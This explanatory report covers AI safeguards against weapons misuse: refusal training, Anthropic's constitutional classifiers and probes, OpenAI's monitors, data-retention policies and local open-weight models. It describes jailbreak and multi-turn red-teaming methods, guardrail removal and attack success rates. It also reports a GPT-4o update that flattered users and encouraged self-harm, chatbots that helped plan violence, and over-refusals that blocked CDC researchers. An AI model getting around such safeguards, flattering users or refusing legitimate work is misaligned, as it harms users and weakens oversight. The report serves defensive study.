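# How AI systems block requests for cyber and biological weapons, and whether private use on a local machine can be policed

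## What is blocked, and where a filter can sit

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks for anyone with an account. The companies behind them block requests for malware (software that damages or breaks into computers), other tools for attacking networks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Most of the safeguards that block these requests run on the companies' own servers. But several developers also publish capable AI systems that anyone can download, and most of these safeguards are missing when such a system runs on a home computer.

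### Models, weights and providers

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. A chatbot's input is a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole pasted file, and its output is usually text or code. The program's response to a prompt depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers based on examples. Anyone who has the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

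A provider is a company that runs a model on its servers and lets other people use it. They reach this hosted model through an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends prompts and receives answers). Users never hold the weights. Every prompt and answer passes through the provider, which can inspect both and can also change the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025. Outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

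An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. People download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and OpenAI could not recall those copies if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Local use means running such a model on one's own machine, with no provider in between. But a hosting firm can also run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it. The firm is then a provider and can put filters around the model, so control depends more on who operates the computer than on whether the weights are public.

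Most reasons for running a model locally are ordinary. A hospital may not want patient records to leave the building, and a security team may want to study an intrusion without sending the evidence to another company. People who run models locally also no longer give up much quality. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer for people who work in policy, puts open-weight models roughly three months behind the best closed ones on average.

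### Four places for a control

Developers can build a control into a model's weights through refusal training, which takes place late in development and teaches the model to decline certain requests. Because this training changes the weights, its effects are copied along with the model file. Its weakness is that it changes how the model uses its knowledge without removing it.

A provider that runs a model on its own server can add a second kind of control around the model. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that screens prompts and answers and can block them. It can also trigger a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Neither the classifier nor the fallback is part of the model's weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open-weight model, and some legitimate businesses will want to use it, but Casper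 and colleagues say anyone with the model can trivially switch it off.

The account is another point of control. A provider can check who a customer is, log what the customer asks, send warnings and close the account. These controls don't apply to a model stored on a user's own hard disk, which runs without an account. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists training, classifiers, limits on access and monitoring after the fact as controls for Fable 5, one of its most capable models of 2026.

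The last place is outside the AI. People who build or use these weapons can be prosecuted, whatever software they used. Other rules and customs govern materials. For example, firms that make synthetic DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues list this screening among the ways a society can protect itself when technical safeguards fail.

After a model is downloaded, safety training is the only safeguard on the model that still applies, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Identity checks, filters on prompts and answers, and oversight of how people use the model all depend on the developer controlling the channel between user and model, and the developer gives up that control by publishing the model. Users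 can also undo the safety training through guardrail removal, which means changing a model's weights to delete its refusals and can take as little as a few steps of additional training. Criminal law and the control of materials still apply because they don't depend on the provider.

Publishing a model also can't be undone. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers. It does little against a motivated person, who can find a copy elsewhere or already has one.

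### Why the line is hard to draw

Filters are hard to build because many harmful requests do not look harmful. Much of the knowledge in question is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner might ask about those components in the same words.

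In computer security the problem is at least as bad, because defenders test a system by attacking it. For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic separates activities that almost never have an honest purpose, such as writing ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), from dual-use activities that often do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. It blocks both by default, but professionals can apply for a looser block on dual-use activities.

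A false positive occurs when a filter blocks a harmless request, such as a patient asking what a blood test means, because it mentions a toxin. Providers deliberately accept some false positives. They can give a classifier a safety margin, setting it to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic knew that blocking almost all biology questions in Fable 5 would frustrate legitimate users, but released it that way because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

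Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could do with other available sources. A model that recites an encyclopedia article on a disease provides almost no uplift, but one that works out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing may provide a lot, even if every fact in its answer is already in print. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group a task with the model and another group the same task without it, for example with only the internet.

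Other users set out to defeat the filter. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. An old example, which many current models resist, is writing the request in Morse code. The provider can study a jailbreak and fix the weakness because the safeguard is still in place, but after guardrail removal, nobody is in a position to restore it.

### One request in three settings

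Suppose someone has the code of a piece of ransomware and asks a model to make it work better.

In the first setting, the request goes to a consumer chatbot such as Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training the model to recognise attempts to produce malicious code, so Claude may decline. Classifiers also run alongside the conversation. If one detects a probable attempt at malware, the system can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely.

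If the request gets through anyway, perhaps because the user has described the code as something else, Anthropic can still review it later, since it retains the prompts and answers of people on its consumer plans. It summarizes individual interactions, searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would reveal, and can then warn the user or close the account. In this setting, the user, the provider's automated systems and potentially its staff can see the request. The model, the classifiers and the people who enforce the rules can each stop it, though those people may act only after the user has the answer.

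Now an employee of a software firm sends the same request through the firm's business account, which has zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing. The provider still has to process the prompt, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that automated safety systems evaluate each interaction under such contracts. So the model can decline the request or a classifier can block it, just as they can for a consumer.

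The two kinds of account differ in what is kept afterwards. On an ordinary business account, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and those logs may contain the text of prompts and answers. With zero data retention, the logs leave out the text, so staff usually have nothing to reread. There are exceptions. Anthropic keeps the verdicts of its safety classifiers under these contracts, and in *API and data retention* it reserves the right to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years. A request to improve ransomware is among the requests most likely to be flagged, so it may well be one of the few that stay on file. OpenAI can also give a customer written notice that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers have flagged.

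The employer can also help enforce the rules. It holds the account, can keep its own logs, and can dismiss the employee, which no AI company can do. OpenAI makes the employer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules.

Zero data retention weakens a provider most against a patient attacker, who spreads the job over many sessions and perhaps several accounts so that each request looks innocent. A check that keeps no record of past exchanges cannot connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for a rule it introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026: business customers who want its most capable models must normally accept 30 days of data storage. OpenAI took a different approach in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two policies. In OpenAI's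 scheme, automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem.

Anthropic has announced a comparable arrangement, in which the logs are stored in the customer's own cloud account and the warnings go to the customer's staff. That suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It looks less suitable when the customer is the attacker, and preventing misuse then depends a good deal on how carefully the provider chose its customers.

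The third setting is a laptop or desktop computer running an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has removed. The user doesn't need to know how to remove them. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else, and *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that such versions are free to download. The request and the answer stay on the user's machine, and the only log is whatever the user chooses to keep. Nobody else, including the developer of the original model, can see the request or stop it.

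The remaining limits are practical. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a household has, and a smaller model may not be good enough at programming to improve the code much. Outside the AI, the only obstacles are the defences of the computers under attack and the law, if investigators ever find out. Controls on materials do nothing about the ransomware, because code needs no ingredients. But a person who had asked the same stripped model about a pathogen would still have to get biological material and work with it, and might run into a supplier that screens its orders.

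The person at that desktop could also be a malware analyst who works locally because hosted models kept blocking the job. A provider can ask such a customer for credentials and relax the filter accordingly, but no one is there to check credentials on a private machine. We therefore need to know how well filters work where they exist, and whether anything can, or should, replace them where they do not.

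## How a model is trained to refuse, and how reliably it does

A newly built language model has learned to predict how a text continues, and it will continue a request for malware as readily as a request for a recipe. Refusal training makes it more likely to continue some requests with a refusal.

### From a written policy to a refusal

Developers start with a policy on what the model should answer and what it should decline. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) outlines one. The company trains Grok to refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm, especially those that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. A working policy has to be far more detailed and settle cases such as whether a nurse may ask about lethal doses.

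The developers then turn the policy into examples, pairing each request with the answer they want, and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more probable. The examples also need to include harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse anything that contains an alarming word, including a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

Examples never cover every request, so developers add preference training. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another AI system marks the one that fits the policy better. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer. In the usual formula, the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The developers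 then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher. OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT this way in 2022, and later methods build on this approach.

Training gives the model a tendency to refuse, spread over billions of weights, rather than a list of banned topics. The method works only because this tendency carries over to requests that weren't in the training examples. It is likely to be weaker, though, when a request looks unlike those examples.

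Early chatbots began answering at once, but many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, says this reasoning helps the company's models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them. The model can write out what an answer would give the user and compare that with the policy before answering.

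Developers have also moved away from all-or-nothing refusals toward safe partial answers. For instance, a model can describe the symptoms and treatment of a poisoning but leave out how to make the poison. OpenAI scores Astra on its safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the policy, so a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part counts as a success. The user's motive matters less under this approach because developers judge what the answer would enable.

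Finally, developers attack their own model and train it on what they find. OpenAI uses AI attackers, including GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks. To check that Astra had learned more than the attacks in its training data, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of that data. Astra refused at a high rate on prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Its predecessors did worse, but OpenAI points out that the attackers had written the prompts to beat those older models, so the comparison favors Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones. Improving on both is hard because the easy way to reduce one error is to accept more of the other.

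### The same question from two people

A model cannot verify who is asking, however well it is trained. A pharmacologist and a poisoner can word a question the same way and both say it is for research. Suppose 10,000 people ask a sensitive question, all of them say they are scientists, and one is lying. Answering them all helps the liar, and refusing them all turns away 9,999 honest people.

Whether it is worse to refuse an honest request or answer a dangerous one depends on the harm at stake. Anthropic considers the combination of AI and biological weapons a low-probability, high-impact scenario, which is an argument for refusing many honest users. But those refusals can also do harm. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working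 with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

Earlier messages sometimes help a model identify a harmful request. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a test in which Claude was asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school, then about the best places in Dublin to buy fixed-blade knives. The last question would look like ordinary shopping on its own, but Claude refused, citing the pattern. Across the whole test, however, Claude withheld practical help in only 49 of 72 cases.

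A provider can also give the model information that the prompt lacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra also applies stricter rules on some subjects to users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18. The same weights can therefore produce different refusals for different users, provided that someone outside the model knows something about them. The provider knows little about most users, so the model has to rely on what they say.

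### A test with terrorist requests

In July 2026 the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of how much a model's response depends on the user's stated purpose. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports the first run of the group's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The testers gave 27 models requests drawn from real terrorist uses and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request stood alone, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second try after a refusal. The testers framed each request in three ways: with an open wish to cause harm, with no particular purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher.

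The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a count based only on first sentences would score those answers as safe. About a third of all answers gave what the testers called usable uplift compared with web search. Roughly one answer in ten therefore neither refused fully nor gave the user much of value.

When the testers changed the stated purpose of requests from explicit harm to research and kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A developer would want some of that rise, because a model should be more careful with someone who says they want to hurt people. But a would-be attacker can leave that out, so an unverified claim to be a researcher is a poor reason to release an answer that is too dangerous to give to a self-declared attacker.

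The 17% means that about one request in six succeeded even when the user stated a harmful aim. But the 27 models included two open-weight versions whose safety training other people had already removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the averages include them and every model answered equally often, they account for about seven of the 17 points. They cannot explain the rise to 42%, because they complied with nearly every request whatever the purpose. Their results are also the clearest sign in the pilot that refusal training has an effect.

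Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. One would expect this gap if developers trained the models on many examples about bombs and few about knives.

To measure uplift, the testers ran automated web searches equivalent to each prompt, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, they also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer is no help. On questions about these weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information online, and nine gave at least one that was technically accurate and detailed enough to act on. These counts include any model that failed even once,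 so they give little indication of how often a model fails. The testers also compared only texts, so they did not measure how much further a person would get with them.

The pilot has other limits. Tech Against Terrorism, which campaigns for tighter testing of AI models, wrote the questions, graded the answers and decided what separated usable help from a harmless generality. The questions were all in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the group's list. Each model gave about 90 answers, with only three or four on each kind of misuse, so small differences in rank mean little.

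The choice of models also matters. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, and a small model that few people use counted as much in the average as Claude. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. That is reasonable for what a persistent user could get from these models, but the results may not be a floor for what the typical chatbot user would get. The organisation also concludes that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, though four closed models are too few to settle the point. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while the two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral came last.

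The test that included the Dublin question suggests that well-known consumer products can also be poor at refusing. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%. The questions were about shootings, stabbings and bombings, so the figures don't measure how these products respond to requests about biology or malware, where developers have concentrated more of their effort.

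### Several turns instead of one

People with a serious purpose rarely give up after one refusal. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at the network equipment company Cisco had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

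The Next Web's article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, but these match the rates in a wider Cisco study from May. That study covered many kinds of harmful request, including hate speech and profanity, and its text gives no separate rate for biological weapons. Cisco does not appear to have published the biological test. The five-turn result therefore shows that three leading chatbots could fail on this subject, but not how often they did or how useful the information was.

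The May study does show what persistence can do in general. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also made 6,986 attacks in the course of 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. An attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's objective. These are the success rates for six of the models:

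| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning off and on, and turning it on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. That fits the idea that a model refuses better when it reasons about the request first, though one model is weak evidence.

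An attack's success depended much more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Conley and Chang sorted the conversations into five families of strategy, whose average success rates ranged from about 20% to 30%. Within each family, the success rates for the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 percentage points or more.

Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, resisted conversations better than single prompts. The two tests probably contained different mixes of requests, so persistence alone does not explain the gap between the columns. Conley and Chang also deliberately chose difficult prompts, so their percentages do not estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. But the figures may understate the problem in another respect, because they count attacks. An average conversation contained nearly five, so the share of conversations in which the attacker got something could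 be higher.

Open-weight models showed the same weakness in an earlier Cisco study. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives success rates for iterative attacks from 25.86% against Google's model to 92.78% against Mistral's, two to ten times the rates for single prompts.

Developers have since released stronger models and begun to use harder tests. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra against adaptive attackers in conversations of several turns, and gave each attacker a limited number of attempts. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of those attempts. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

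A budget is a sensible measure because small failure rates add up over repeated tries. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts. At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 25 tries if each try were independent. Real tries are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal.

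Failures have also happened outside the laboratory. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on such questions from the summer of 2025. Most concerned poisons. According to The Next Web, biology and terrorism experts who read some of the conversations judged the information "dangerously accurate". Accurate information does not necessarily provide uplift, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. OpenAI was able to ban the accounts involved because it had a way of noticing the conversations after the model had answered.

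### Why providers add a second system

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the bare model and says the classifiers it adds in production make harmful help much harder to get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers against misuse for hacking: trained refusals, safety classifiers, and detection after the fact.

Providers add the extra layers partly because the model has two jobs. It has to help the user and also judge whether that user should get help, and a long conversation gives the user many chances to exploit the conflict between the two. A classifier only has to judge, and it can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking request. The provider can also retrain the classifier or make it stricter without changing the model itself.

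Adding a classifier also reduces the share of attacks that succeed. If one attack in four gets a harmful answer from the model and the classifier misses one in twenty of those answers, one attack in 80 gets through. This assumes that the two fail independently, which they may not, since wording that gets past the model can also get past a classifier trained on similar examples.

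## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer who wants a classifier to block requests for weapons must first decide, in some detail, which requests those are. Anthropic lists these decisions in a constitution, which describes in ordinary language the kinds of content the classifier should allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

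The constitution needs a list of permitted topics for the same reason that refusal training needs harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the announcement, therefore contrasts harmless topics such as high-school chemistry and common medicines with harmful ones such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

### From a list to a working filter

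A classifier learns from many examples, and real requests for chemical weapons are too rare to supply them. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated examples with a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. They prompted it for requests in every category of the constitution, then for harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals.

The researchers then varied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker added new attacks, some spread over several turns. To reduce false positives, the team mixed in harmless material from outside contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can add it to the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attackers to provide them.

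The finished system had two classifiers, both language models retrained for this one job. The input classifier screened the request. The output classifier had a harder task, because a chatbot displays its answer while still producing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the classifier had waited for the complete answer, the user would either have seen all of it before it could be blocked or have faced a blank screen until it was finished. So after every token the classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and when the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

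In training, each example answer has one label, harmful or harmless. At every token, the classifier gives a probability p that the answer is harmful. The penalty is −log p if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adds up the penalties over all the tokens, so the total is lower the earlier the classifier recognises a harmful answer.

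The developer also chooses the threshold, and can create a safety margin by setting it low.

The system also has to stop an answer once a classifier flags it. Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error explained why one tester seemed to have beaten an early version outright. The system had sent the user up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

### How the first version held up

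Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming it, which means having people try to break it. The company invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. The company estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None found such a jailbreak, though some extracted harmful information on individual questions.

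The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened the system to public testing for a week, challenging people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

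The test conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real wrongdoer could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them after studying the attacks. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

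The first version also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%, which is a lot for a filter that has nothing to block in almost every conversation.

### Judging request and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that Anthropic published in January 2026. It starts with a weakness in the old design, in which each classifier saw only the question or only the answer. An answer such as "the second one, but half as much" means nothing without the question. Some attacks exploited this by producing answers that looked innocent on their own.

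The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the conversation that led to it. Successful attacks fell by more than half, but the filter used 50% more computing power.

To reduce the computing required, the team built a cascade. A first classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more. The first stage can be oversensitive without annoying users, because its false alarms use a little extra computing time and do not lead directly to a refusal.

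### A probe inside the model

For the final version the team replaced the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. As a model produces each token, every layer of its network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the system normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The formula that turns a reward model's score difference into a probability also turns the total z, called a logit, into a probability of harm, so a logit of zero means 50% and higher logits mean harm is more likely.

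The probe needs little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. They put a separate classifier with four billion parameters at about eight billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

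A simple probe makes too many mistakes, so the team made two changes to its training. The first was to average the logit over 16 tokens, because a single odd token can push it up. The deployed system uses a running average. With averaging, a brief spike has little effect, while a passage that is harmful throughout still scores high.

The second technique addresses the fact that a harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence, while the training label covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% on that shared opening, which is too high for an innocent sentence. The researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens where the probe's harm score was high. Training then barely penalises the probe for rating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm, since one alarm is enough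 to stop an answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, and about 1.4% of attacks got through. That rate was nearly as low as that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two logits:

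final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives 3, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −2, which suggests none. The final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, still on the harmful side of zero. With −4 from the classifier, the score would be −0.15. A strong result from either one can therefore outweigh a mild result from the other.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together beat a pair of external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two making different errors, because their scores were less correlated than those of the external pair. One was therefore more likely to catch what the other missed, which partly answers the worry that stacked safeguards may all fail on the same wording.

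### The two generations compared

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or five in 10,000, for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The two percentages are not really comparable. The older one was the rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their own rebuilt copy of the first version refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third.

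The same comparison covers the intermediate steps. An attack counts as a high-risk weakness here if it gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the filter (first version = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
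| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final version's large gain is in cost. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% before. It refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its lead in resistance to attack is also less certain than the table suggests, because testers found only one weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If they had found a second, the rate would have been 1.01 per 100,000 attempts, worse than that of the plain cascade.

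### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. In this test, a universal jailbreak is a single attack that gets answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. An attack that worked on six or seven questions would not count. Testers did find one high-risk weakness after 30 hours of work.

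The developers chose this standard because they expect a weapon project to involve many steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner needs correct, detailed help with many of them and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally leaves the beginner stuck. The argument is weaker for an expert who needs help with one difficult step.

The result also depends on who attacked the system and for how long. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, less than half the time spent on the public demonstration of its predecessor, but they were offered a top reward of $35,000 and given sample questions with the grading criteria. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

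A jailbreak that gets past the filter can also make the model much less capable. When Anthropic tested Claude on a benchmark of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, some kinds of attack lowered its score from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied a lot between attacks, though, and Anthropic expects that people could find methods that reduce performance less.

OpenAI takes this loss into account when it rates jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it asked four private firms to look for attacks that unlocked forbidden help and left the model able to use its skills. None of the firms found one, though they got more feedback about each block than ordinary users do. In its own searches, OpenAI had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that yielded help with attack code. The company says it has since added mitigations, and it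 expects any model of this type to have some universal jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's monitors for biology

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage sorts messages by topic. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A homework question about cell division would probably go to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe would let it pass. Sorting by topic sends more messages to the second stage, which uses more computing power, but a topic may be harder to disguise than a purpose.

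The second stage blocks some dual-use help that the model's own training would allow. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

A common measure for such a system is recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports 93.5% recall on the most important prompts that testers used in six tasks that stood in for creating new biological threats. A year earlier, according to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI had reported 84% recall for that product's monitor. The tests differed, so the two figures can't be compared to measure progress.

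SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best performers on this test combine trained refusals with system-level safeguards and refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts.

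The 95.3% means that nearly one harmless request in 20 got no useful answer. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's 0.05% because every question in SecureBio's test was about biology, whereas Anthropic's figure covers all traffic, including requests for help with cover letters. An average over all users doesn't show how often a filter interrupts the few whose work is close to the subject it screens for. A microbiologist who asked 20 questions a day like those in the test could expect about one refusal a day.

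SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes a case in which the classifiers made up for a failure of the model. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, while earlier models had usually done better in the same condition. Every variant with the full safeguards refused. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem, and the new variant refused every request on the task. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately so that they are less likely to share a weakness, and in this case they did not share one.

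### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Agency staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written so that it could be shared outside classified settings.

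The agency and Anthropic could not show each other their best evidence because the agency had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They agreed to use artificial examples instead, and Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts whose labels the agency could check. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

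All the errors in the test were missed weapons prompts, so 5.2% of the weapons prompts must equal 3.8% of the whole set. That means nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons, whereas almost none are in real traffic. The test also included few harmless prompts. If there were 100, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

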